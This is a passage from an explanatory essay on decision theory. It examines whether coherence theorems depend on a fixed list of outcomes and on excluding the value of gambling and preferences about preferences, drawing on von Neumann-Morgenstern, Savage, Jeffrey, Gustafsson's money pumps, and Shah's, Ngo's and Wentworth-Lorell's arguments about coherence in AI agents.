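# Do coherent preferences require a fixed framework that excludes randomness and preferences about preferences?

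## What does a coherence theorem take as given?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and wants. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything able to deliberate and act. Much of the subject is normative, and philosophers and economists ask what conditions an agent's preferences ought to meet, whatever the agent likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this "a minimal account of rationality". The orthodox theory is expected utility theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

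Coherence theorems provide much of the support for that slogan. A coherence theorem links conditions on an agent's preferences or choices to the existence of a utility function, which is an assignment of numbers that reproduces the agent's ranking. (Philosophers more often call these results representation theorems.) The mathematician constructs the numbers from the agent's comparisons, so the agent doesn't need to represent them mentally. Each theorem starts with a set of things to compare, and its conditions apply only to members of that set.

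An outcome is whatever a theory treats as a final result that an agent can rank. An option is something the agent can choose, and it leads either to one certain outcome or to one of several, each with some probability. A framework consists of the outcomes, the options and a decision about which differences between outcomes count, all settled before anyone judges whether the preferences are coherent.

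Whether preferences look coherent can depend on how a framework describes the outcomes. Bonanno (2015) opens a textbook on game theory with a television game in which Sarah and Steven each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. A selfish Sarah cares only about her own winnings, so a list of three outcomes ($100,000, $50,000, nothing) is enough to describe her preferences. Bonanno also describes a fair-minded Sarah who likes the even split best and who, if she gets nothing, would rather Steven got the money. The three-item list treats both cases where she gets nothing as the same outcome, so she seems to prefer that outcome to itself. If the list also includes Steven's winnings, the same preferences form an orderly ranking.

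### The axioms and the theorem

A preference is a comparative attitude, in which an agent prefers one thing to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), logicians assume that every preference relation ranges over a specified set, because the formal structure would not be determinate enough without one. In most applications, at most one member of the set can come true.

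A ≿ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not. It is indifferent between them when both hold. Completeness requires that for any A and B in the set, A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Transitivity requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it is fair to doubt that a rational agent must have a view. How serious the doubt is depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, since the agent will end up choosing something. If they are judgements about what is better, an agent may simply not have made the judgement. Many theorists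 therefore adopt a weaker requirement, proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that it be possible to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences without breaking any of the other rules.

With a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are enough for an ordinal utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options. These numbers carry no information beyond the order, so their averages cannot be used to compare risky options. Suppose one coin toss leads to results numbered 2 and 4, and another to results numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Relabeling the 5 as a 10 preserves the order of the four results but raises the second toss's average to 5, so the second toss now looks better.

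John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944), following an idea Frank Ramsey had in 1926, added lotteries to the set of things the agent ranks in order to get numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and pA + (1 − p)B stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

The Stanford entry on decision theory uses three holidays to show how lotteries can place options on a scale. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To locate Bangkok, we offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the scale. Its value is then 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they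 are set at 1 and 5.

That procedure assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed this assumption by adding two conditions to completeness and transitivity and applying all four to lotteries.

Independence is the condition that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. In symbols, if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Our traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, so she must also prefer "heads Cardiff, tails Amsterdam" to "heads Bangkok, tails Amsterdam".

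Continuity is the condition that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is low enough. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. An agent who would refuse any gamble with a chance of death, however small the chance and however large the prize, violates continuity.

The theorem then runs as follows. Take a set of outcomes and all the lotteries that give positive probability to finitely many of them. An agent's preferences over those lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries L and M,

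L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where a lottery L that gives outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the expected utility

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit: any other that works has the form a·u + b, with a positive. (The two holiday scales above differ in just this way, by 4u + 1.)

The function u assigns a utility to each outcome, and a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. Two gambles that give the same outcomes the same probabilities are the same object, however those probabilities were produced. So anything the agent cares about has to appear in the description of some outcome, or the theory leaves it out. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, builds this requirement into its definition of a final outcome as "a description of the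 world that captures everything that the agent cares about".

This definition is sensible but awkward to apply, because the theorist has to list the outcomes before testing whether the preferences are coherent, and has to know a good deal about what the agent cares about before listing them.

### Lotteries, acts and propositions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is one of several coherence theorems. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* says the best-known ones differ in their "constraints and ontologies", and the difference in ontology matters more here. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the probabilities are part of what the agent ranks. The agent might rank a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, for example, and the theorem takes the 3/4 as given.

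Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), wanted to derive the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. He started with a set of states (ways the world might be, for all the agent knows) and a set of consequences, his word for outcomes. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, there is a probability function P over states and a utility function u over consequences such that the agent weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

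Σ P(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)u(g(s)),

with both sums running over the states s.

Savage's agent must rank a large set of acts, because *every* function from states to consequences counts as one. With two states (rain and no rain) and three consequences (soaked, dry but carrying an umbrella, and dry with both hands free), there are 3² = 9 acts. Some are familiar, such as carrying the umbrella whatever the weather. A less familiar one leaves the agent dry with both hands free if it rains and soaked if it does not. Another leaves the agent soaked whatever the weather. Savage's proof relies on such constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state.

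Critics object that many of these acts make no sense, and later work has weakened the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credits Gaifman and Liu (2018) with recovering essentially Savage's result using only two distinct constant acts. It also credits Bradley (2007) with a similar result that doesn't require every function to be an act but adds structure elsewhere.

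Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), with mathematics by Ethan Bolker, dropped the division into states, acts and consequences. Their agent ranks propositions. "It rains" is one, and so is "I take the umbrella". The set is an algebra, which means that whenever it contains A and B it also contains "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". (The contradiction is in the algebra too, but the agent does not rank it.) Each proposition has a probability and a desirability, the latter being how good the agent would find the news that the proposition is true. For A and B that cannot both be true, and that do not both have probability zero, Jeffrey's averaging formula is

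Des(A or B) = [P(A)·Des(A) + P(B)·Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose "Anna visits" has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, "Ben visits" has probability 0.3 and desirability 5, and they never both visit. Then "Anna or Ben visits" has desirability (2 + 1.5)/0.5 = 7. This is between 5 and 10, but closer to 5 because Ben is more likely to visit.

The formula resembles expected utility, but the weights have a different source. Von Neumann and Morgenstern can set p to any value and ask the agent to rank the result, whereas Jeffrey's weights are the agent's own probabilities, which the theorist can't set. To ask how the agent feels about a fair coin deciding between Anna and Ben, the theorist needs the algebra to include the proposition "a fair coin decides between Anna and Ben". Its desirability is again an average over the ways it could come true, but those ways now include the coin, and Jeffrey's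 theory doesn't require "Anna visits because the coin chose her" to be exactly as desirable as "Anna visits".

Propositions about the agent itself can enter in the same way, though Isaac Levi objected that an agent cannot sensibly assign probabilities to its own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes cite both this objection and replies by Joyce and by Rabinowicz that such probabilities are meaningful and often needed in deliberation.

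Bolker's version of the algebra is also atomless, meaning that any proposition that is not a contradiction can be divided into more specific ones without end. There is then no finest description of how things turn out, and so no list of final outcomes. The agent's preferences in this setting do not determine a single probability function, which is a loss by Savage's standards. The theorem still takes one algebra of propositions as fixed, and its axioms apply to a ranking of that algebra.

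### Theorems and arguments

These results show that if preferences satisfy the axioms, a representation of a certain form exists, but they give no reason to obey the axioms. Someone who violates independence can accept every line of von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof without changing their preferences.

A coherence argument is meant to give a reason for satisfying the theorem's conditions by showing that an agent who breaks one does worse by its own standards. It usually relies on a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Gustafsson develops such arguments for each axiom separately. He reports compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something that is almost a money pump for continuity. His arguments need premises that are not in the theorem, including that the agent knows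 in advance which trades it will be offered and that its preferences stay the same throughout.

Usage of the term "coherence theorem" varies. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, from an online collection of explanatory articles, defines one as a result on which an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way, "or else penalty Y happens". This definition makes the argument part of the theorem, and Arbital's own examples do not fit it very well. Its statement of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem mentions no penalty. Dutch book arguments do involve a penalty (a set of bets that loses money for certain), but they constrain the odds at which an agent bets, and so its degrees of belief. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, meaning strategies for which some alternative does better in at least one case and worse in none. As Arbital states it, though,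 the theorem assumes a utility function over outcomes, so it can hardly show that an agent must have one. It seems better to use separate names for the theorem and the argument.

The distinction matters for any objection to a framework, because a bad framework can cause two different problems. It might leave the axioms with nothing definite to apply to, or make them false of the agent, so that the theorem doesn't apply. Or the theorem might apply but the argument might still fail, because what looked like a loss wasn't one by the agent's standards.

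### The claim under examination

The complaint consists of three claims: coherence means something only inside a fixed framework, that framework excludes randomness, and it also excludes preferences about preferences.

- The outcomes must be fixed. Whether preferences are coherent has an answer only relative to a list of outcomes, and a view of which differences between them count, that nobody revises once the testing has begun.
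- Randomness must be left out. The agent may not value or dislike a lottery as such, over and above the outcomes it might lead to.
- Meta-preferences must be left out. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, like a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes, and the claim is that coherence breaks down or becomes empty once the agent's ranking includes these.

(The claim about randomness can't sensibly mean that lotteries themselves must go, given that von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent ranks nothing else.)

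Fixing the list of outcomes, excluding chance and excluding preferences about preferences are separate conditions. A theorist could list "won the job by a fair draw" and "won the job through favouritism" as separate outcomes from the start and never change the list, and chance would still matter to the agent. A theorist could also leave out chance and preferences about preferences but keep changing the list. Evidence for one condition is therefore not automatically evidence for the others.

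The claim has no single author, and people who make it tend to run its parts together. One early statement comes from a commenter in an online discussion of lotteries. The post had argued that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and B to B for certain, since the gamble cannot turn out worse than B and might turn out better. (This follows from independence, with B as the third option.) The commenter replied that adding the lottery changes the circumstances in which the agent computed that A was better than B. The commenter also said that it upsets a meta-preference, namely the agent's earlier judgement that working out this ranking was worth doing rather than something else.

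In the example, a buyer who wants to build a laboratory is choosing between two plots of land, and slightly prefers plot A to plot B. If she takes B outright, she can apply for permits and have her architect start work today. If she enters a draw for one plot or the other, she has to wait until the end of the month to learn which she will get. She might reasonably take B over the draw, even though she prefers A to B. Another participant answered that B now stood for two outcomes, plot B known about today and plot B known about in a month, and that no axiom fails once they have separate names. The commenter more or less conceded the point. But this answer preserves the axiom by adding to the list of outcomes after the buyer has already stated her preferences.

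## Do the theorems leave lotteries out, or do they need them?

A theory could exclude randomness by leaving lotteries off the list of things the agent ranks, or by keeping them on the list but valuing them only for the outcomes they might lead to. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory keeps lotteries on the list and depends on them.

### Ranking sure outcomes

When the agent ranks only sure outcomes, completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* state the theorem for any finite or countable set, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They add that only a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function.

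The proof for a finite set is short. Give each outcome x a score U(x), equal to the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. Suppose x ≿ y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's score is no lower than y's. Now suppose that x ≿ y fails. By completeness, y ≻ x. By transitivity again, y is at least as good as everything that x is at least as good as, and y also gets a point for itself, which x doesn't get. So y's score is strictly higher. It follows that x ≿ y exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y). (For a countably infinite set, give the outcomes weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and add up weights instead of counting.)

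If a ≻ b ≻ c, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. These utilities are only ordinal, so any other numbers in the same order would work, such as 10, 5, 0 or 10, 9, 0. A preference relation shows how an individual ranks the options but not how strongly she feels about them (Osborne and Rubinstein, *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, 2023).

An agent's preferences can be compared to answers to a questionnaire with one question for every pair of alternatives. Three outcomes make three pairs, and the agent can answer each question in three ways (one is better, the other is better, or they are equally good), so there are 27 possible sets of answers. Only 13 are transitive, and the other 14 are incoherent. Of the transitive sets, six are strict orders, six have a tie between two outcomes with the third above or below, and one has all three tied.

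So coherence is a real constraint even without lotteries, since about half of the possible answer sheets fail it. But a sheet can fail only by leaving a gap or violating transitivity, and there are only 13 kinds of coherent agent.

### What lotteries add

Consider two agents who both prefer a to b and b to c. The first has utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for these outcomes, and the second has 10, 9 and 0. They make the same choice from any set of sure outcomes, but they can choose differently when one option is a gamble. If each is offered either b for certain or a 60 percent chance of a and a 40 percent chance of c, the gamble has an expected utility of 6 for both, so the first agent takes it and the second takes b. The second agent would prefer the gamble only if the chance of a were above 90 percent.

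The order a ≻ b ≻ c therefore doesn't determine the utility of b. If we set the utility of a at 1 and of c at 0, b can have any utility strictly between them, and each value describes a different agent. Each of the six strict orders thus allows a continuum of possible agents once we include preferences over lotteries. The seven orders with ties do not, because they have no outcome strictly between the best and the worst. Bonanno shows that a theorist can recover the whole utility function for m outcomes with at most m − 1 questions. The theorist asks for the ranking of the outcomes, then uses each remaining question to find the utility of one intermediate outcome, as the traveller's odds did for Bangkok.

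A diagram in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk*, from the same course, illustrates this. It plots each lottery over a, b and c as a point, with the probability of b on the horizontal axis and the probability of a on the vertical axis. The lotteries fill a triangle whose corners are the three sure outcomes. An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good, and independence requires these curves to be parallel straight lines. The lines have a slope of −1/2 for the agent with utilities 10, 5, 0 and −9/10 for the one with utilities 10, 9, 0. Both agents rank the sure outcomes the same way, so a theorist couldn't work out the slope from those rankings alone.

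The theorem supports reading the slope as a measure of how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another only in the context of lotteries. According to the encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, the utilities are cardinal (the sizes of the differences mean something, as well as the order) only because of the probabilities in the lotteries, and not in any other context. For the second agent, the step from c up to b is nine times as large as the step from b up to a. She might turn down the 60 percent gamble because b pleases her almost as much as a does, or because she thinks b is about halfway between a and c and is cautious about risk. Her choices and utilities would be the same in either case.

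Lotteries also create new ways to be incoherent. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $1 million be x, and the utility of $3 million be y. The first preference requires x > y/2 and the second requires y/3 > 2x/3, or y/2 > x, so no utilities satisfy both.

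These preferences violate independence. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each, and the mixing reverses the person's ranking. Gustafsson has a money pump for such cases. The person's ranking of the sure outcomes is coherent, though, so no incoherence would show up in a theory without lotteries.

### Continuity and preferences that come in layers

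Continuity is also a condition on lotteries, and it excludes agents with lexicographic preferences, whom many people would not call confused. Such an agent always puts one consideration first and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who will not accept any risk of death to get the second bar. We can assign each outcome a pair of numbers, the first for survival and the second for candy. Two bars get (1, 2), one bar gets (1, 1), and death gets (0, 0). She prefers the lottery with the higher average survival number, and compares the average candy numbers only if the survival averages are equal.

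She satisfies completeness and transitivity, because any two pairs can be compared this way and the comparisons never go in a circle. She also satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks both differences between their averages by the same factor, so whichever was ahead stays ahead. But no single utility function represents her preferences. If two bars have utility 1 and death has utility 0, one bar must have some utility v below 1. She would then have to prefer a gamble that gives two bars with a probability greater than v, and death otherwise, to one bar, but she rejects every such gamble.

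Bonanno's questions would fail with her for the same reason. She prefers two bars to one if the chance of getting them is 1, but prefers the one bar at any lower chance, so no chance makes her indifferent.

(Lexicographic preferences also explain why the theorem for sure outcomes covered only finite and countable sets. Suppose the outcomes are all pairs of real numbers, ranked by the first number and then by the second. Each value of the first number would need a stretch of the utility scale to itself, with a fraction somewhere inside it. There are only countably many fractions, and there are more real numbers than that. So this ranking is complete and transitive and has no utility function.)

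Gustafsson argues that she is irrational, starting from the fact that she would give something up for the second bar. Suppose she prefers one and a half bars to one bar. She also prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death. By transitivity, she prefers one and a half bars to any such gamble. So if she starts with a gamble that is almost certain to give her two bars, she will give up half a bar to have the rest for sure, however small the chance of death. Gustafsson calls this the Lexi-Pessimist Pump.

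The Lexi-Optimist Pump works on an agent with the opposite fault, who prefers any chance of some supreme good, however slight, to an ordinary good. That agent would pay a fixed sum for a tiny chance of the supreme good, so an exploiter could take the money and almost certainly never have to deliver the good.

Neither is quite a money pump, because these agents get something for their payment, either a slightly lower risk or a slightly better chance. Gustafsson therefore adds a principle he calls Limit Unexploitability. Roughly, it forbids giving up a fixed amount to an exploiter when the result is arbitrarily likely to be what the agent would have had anyway, minus the payment. He grants that this may not be as plausible as the corresponding principle for ordinary money pumps, but he still finds it compelling. One objection is that the supreme good might be infinitely better than the alternative.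 Gustafsson answers that the agent should then be willing to pay any finite amount for the slightest increase in the probability of getting it, and that this seems fanatical.

The charge of fanaticism has some force against the optimist, but less against the person with the candy, who gives up half a bar to avoid a real chance of dying and gets exactly what she wanted. Walking to the shop also carries some risk of death, though, so if candy only ever breaks exact ties, she will hardly ever act on her liking for it. This is a good reason to doubt that many people have such preferences, but it doesn't show that anyone who did have them would be incoherent. Continuity seems to be needed mainly so that one real number can represent each outcome.

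### Where the drawing disappears

The theorem relies heavily on lotteries, but it assigns no value to the process of drawing. We can identify the exact step that rules out any such value.

A compound lottery is a lottery with other lotteries among its prizes. Bonanno gives an example with four outcomes. A first draw sends the agent to one of three branches, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. One branch gives an outcome straight away, and the other two lead to a second draw.

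| Branch | o₁ | o₂ | o₃ | o₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second draw (probability 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| o₁ at once (probability 1/4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second draw (probability 1/4) | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Final probability | 28/60 | 5/60 | 13/60 | 14/60 |

The bottom row comes from multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the results for each outcome. For o₁, this is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/5 = 28/60. Replacing the compound lottery with its bottom row is called reduction. A single draw from 60 tickets, of which 28 are marked o₁, 5 o₂, 13 o₃ and 14 o₄, has the same bottom row, so it counts as the same lottery in the theory. Reduction discards the number of draws, the suspense between them, and who ran them or how fairly.

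The framework assumes reduction before stating any axioms. As MIT OpenCourseWare points out, writing lotteries as probability distributions already assumes that the agent cares only about the consequences and can work out the final probabilities. Bonanno's independence axiom uses compound lotteries, but only as a step in a calculation, because the agent ranks only simple lotteries. An agent who prefers two draws to one with the same final odds violates no axiom here, because the framework cannot express her preference, just as the three-item list of prizes could not express the fair-minded Sarah's. If a theorist listed one-stage and two-stage draws as different options, reduction would be an extra axiom that an agent could violate.

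Without reduction, we would lose the step that the "expected" in expected utility comes from, as Bonanno's proof shows. Suppose an agent finds b exactly as good as a gamble with a 90 percent chance of a and a 10 percent chance of c. Consider a lottery that gives a with probability 0.2, b with probability 0.5 and c with probability 0.3. Independence lets us replace b with the equally good gamble. Reduction then turns the result into a lottery with a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 chance of a and a 0.35 chance of c. We can convert every lottery this way into some chance of a with c as the alternative, and the agent prefers whichever gives the higher chance of a. If a, b and c have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, the original lottery's expected utility is also 0.65, because it is the probability of a, found by multiplying along the branches. An agent who minded going through a second draw could reject the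 initial replacement, since it swaps a sure b for another gamble.

The agent can still be averse to risk. Bonanno calls someone risk averse if she would rather have a money lottery's average payout for certain than play the lottery, and he holds that rationality cannot dictate an attitude to risk. The theorem allows for her caution by having each extra dollar add less utility than the one before. It doesn't allow for a dislike of gambling as such. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, stresses that von Neumann and Morgenstern were quite clear about this omission, and thinks that others have often misinterpreted their utility functions by paying too little attention to it. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern as writing that a specific utility of gambling "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level".

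The buyer who wants to build a laboratory has this kind of complaint. She might not object to a draw held this morning, but a probability distribution over "plot A" and "plot B" cannot represent a month's wait.

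## Can any behaviour be made coherent by redescribing its outcomes?

The buyer who wants to build a laboratory no longer looks incoherent if we treat "plot B, known about today" and "plot B, known about in a month" as separate outcomes, and neither does the fair-minded Sarah if the list of prizes includes Steven's. Both changes seem right because each adds something the person cares about. But if a theorist can redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference looks incoherent, it isn't clear that any preference must count as incoherent.

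Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a construction to argue that any behaviour at all is coherent under some description of its outcomes. He was responding to an argument that advanced AI systems will be coherent, because incoherence is wasteful, and will therefore pursue goals in a way that could be dangerous. Since any behaviour can be described as coherent, Shah replied, coherence alone can't support this conclusion.

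### A utility function for every policy

Let the outcomes be world-histories. A world-history specifies everything that happens from beginning to end, including the agent's own choices. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation, where a situation includes everything that has happened so far. Take any policy π and define a utility function over world-histories h:

U(h) = 1 if the agent acts as π prescribes throughout h, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

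An agent that follows π is certain to end up in a history with utility 1, even if chance determines which one. The expected utility of π is therefore 1, and since no history has a higher utility, π maximises expected utility, whatever π is. A policy that departs from π with probability q has an expected utility of 1 − q. An agent that ranks lotteries over histories by their expected U also satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

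(A variant awards one point for each step at which the agent does what π prescribes. It needs a fixed number of steps. Otherwise an agent whose policy is to switch itself off at once could do better by disobeying, staying on, and collecting points for correct behaviour afterwards.)

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) notes that the idea is older than Shah's use of it. She illustrates it with a creature that just twitches on the ground, which might want to make exactly that twitch at that point in history. Her more familiar example is someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back where she started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited her, because she wanted to visit Paris.

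This construction can give odd descriptions of people. The person in the earlier example takes a certain $1 million over a gamble on $3 million, but gambles on the $3 million when she might get nothing either way. If U gives 1 to every history in which she chooses this way, both choices maximise expected utility, but winning the gamble has the same utility as losing it, so U describes her as indifferent to winning. A subtler function could match her choices and still rank winning above losing, by giving a low utility to ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million. But a theorist would need to know more about her than her choices to know that this was the right function.

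So the construction makes coherence of behaviour trivial, which is different from coherence of preference. Richard Ngo, who largely agrees with Shah, draws this distinction in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, coherence is a property of preferences at one moment, and most of those preferences are hypothetical. Only one of the outcomes will occur, so nobody can watch the agent choose between every pair. An agent that ranked three world-histories in a circle would violate transitivity, however detailed the histories were, but its behaviour would not reveal the violation.

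### States or histories

To say what it would mean for behaviour over time to be coherent, Ngo tries out two definitions.

On the state-based definition, an outcome is a snapshot of the universe at one instant. Behaviour is coherent if the choices fit some coherent ranking of lotteries over snapshots, and if some assignment of utilities u to snapshots makes every choice the best one available. The value V of being in a state s is then

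V(s) = u(s) + maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In words, a state is worth whatever it is worth in itself, plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. The agent can take the past into account only as evidence about the present and future.

On the history-based definition, an outcome is a whole world-history, as in Shah's construction.

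Ngo compares them using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose she could have stayed put each time. The state-based definition counts this as incoherent, because she has paid $150 to be where she was. The history-based definition doesn't, because she might like round trips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument about advanced AI Ngo is examining, uses the same journey as an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that he can't have had whole histories in mind. (Even the state-based verdict depends on an assumption about what she wants. If her bank balance is part of the state, then San Francisco with $150 less is a new state, and someone who wanted to be poorer could coherently make the trip.)

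Ngo objects that any set of observed choices would satisfy the history-based definition. Some utility function always gives the highest utility to the histories in which the agent made those choices.

One of his objections to the state-based definition is that it excludes some reasonable aims. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world contains enough information to settle whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. A musician has the same kind of aim if he wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. So do people who care about keeping promises or acting honestly, as almost everyone does to some extent.

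The state-based definition is also nearly as empty as its rival. The traveller never returns to quite the same state, because she is older, the sun has moved, and she remembers the trip. Every choice she makes is therefore between states she has never faced before, so no series of choices can show that she ranks the same states inconsistently. We ordinarily ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call them inconsistent, although only the second offer leads to having an ice cream *and* remembering having refused one. But no coherence theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television.

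Ngo concludes that the state-based definition has content only if we sort states by the features that humans consider important, leaving out features that extend over time. He thinks the standard arguments no longer apply at that point, and that it would be better to give up formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour. (He later added that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad thrust.)

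That conclusion seems too strong. If the traveller doesn't care about static or the position of the sun, then a list that omits them is accurate for her, and the axioms apply to it as well as to any other. Ngo's examples do show that the mathematics doesn't determine what belongs on the list.

### When only the end has value

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, shows how much restricting the list of outcomes can achieve. In its model, an agent moves through a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent's state and action determine the next state, with no chance involved. Only the final state has value, and earlier states and actions matter only as ways of reaching it.

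If all the final states are equally good, every policy is optimal, because nothing the agent does matters. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are optimal *only* in this trivial case, and that these are exactly the policies whose choices, taken together, are inconsistent across all the final states.

Suppose someone ends each evening at either the gym (A) or the cinema (B). Some days she sets out from home (X) and other days from the office (Y), and she can reach both places from either. She goes to the gym from home and to the cinema from the office. Her choice from home is optimal only if the gym is at least as good as the cinema, u(A) ≥ u(B), and her choice from the office is optimal only if u(B) ≥ u(A). So if A and B are the only final states, her policy is optimal only if u(A) = u(B), meaning she doesn't care where she ends up.

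The same reasoning works over more steps. Suppose going to the gym leads to being asleep by ten, going to the cinema leads to being asleep by midnight, and only the hour of sleep has value. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from it, so if the gym and the cinema must be equally good, being asleep by ten and by midnight must be equally good too. If one inconsistency forces A and B to be equal and another forces B and C to be equal, then A and C are also equal. If these equalities connect every final state, the policy is optimal only in the trivial case where all final states have the same value. But if some final state C is not connected to A and B, because the policy never goes there when A or B is available, then the policy is optimal with u(A) = u(B) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the utilities of someone who wants to avoid C.

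Wentworth and Lorell give the example of an agent whose policy is always to stay in its current state, even though it could move to any other. Whichever state the agent starts in must be a best final state, so all states must be equally good. This policy therefore fails the test.

The result still holds approximately if the policy only comes within a small amount ε of the best achievable value, in which case the values of A and B can differ by at most ε. It also requires no trades and no one trying to exploit the agent, but it does depend on the restriction to final states.

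| What can have value | Gym from home is optimal if | Cinema from the office is optimal if |
|---|---|---|
| The final place only | u(A) ≥ u(B) | u(B) ≥ u(A) |
| The final place, plus a reward r for each step | r(X→A) + u(A) ≥ r(X→B) + u(B) | r(Y→B) + u(B) ≥ r(Y→A) + u(A) |
| The final place together with the route | u(A via X) ≥ u(B via X) | u(B via Y) ≥ u(A via Y) |

With rewards for steps, we can set u(A) = 5 and u(B) = 0, so that she prefers the gym. If the step from the office to the cinema has a reward of 6 and the other steps have none, going from the office to the cinema gives her 6 and going to the gym gives her 5. From home, the gym gives her 5 and the cinema 0. Her policy is now the only optimal one. Wentworth and Lorell point out that this always works, because a large enough reward for whatever the policy does next will outweigh everything that comes later.

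If the final state includes the route, there are four final states instead of two, and the two choices share none of them. We can then set u(A via X) and u(B via Y) to 1 and the others to 0. The theorem needs paths that start in different places and meet, so that the agent faces the same choice twice. If every state contains a complete record of how the agent got there, paths never meet. A final state with a complete record is a world-history, and assigning 1 to the histories that the policy leads to is the same as Shah's construction.

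Both ways of escaping the theorem can be legitimate. The walk from the office to the gym might be along a busy road, which would be a drawback of that step. Or she might enjoy exercise only when she is fresh, so that "the gym after a day at work" and "the gym after a day at home" are different outcomes for her. In either case, a theorist who assigned value only to the final place would misdescribe her preferences. But if her doctor has asked how well her evenings serve her fitness, only the final place matters, and her policy is wasteful.

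### The last apple

Economists had met the same problem earlier, in work on what a person's choices reveal. A menu is a set of options from which an agent will choose, and a choice function C assigns to each menu the option or options the agent would choose. Economists have proposed many conditions for the internal consistency of a choice function, which they can check by looking only at the choices.

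One of these, which Amartya Sen called condition α, is that an option chosen from a menu must also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. Removing other options can't make the best one worse than those that remain, just as the tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in her own class.

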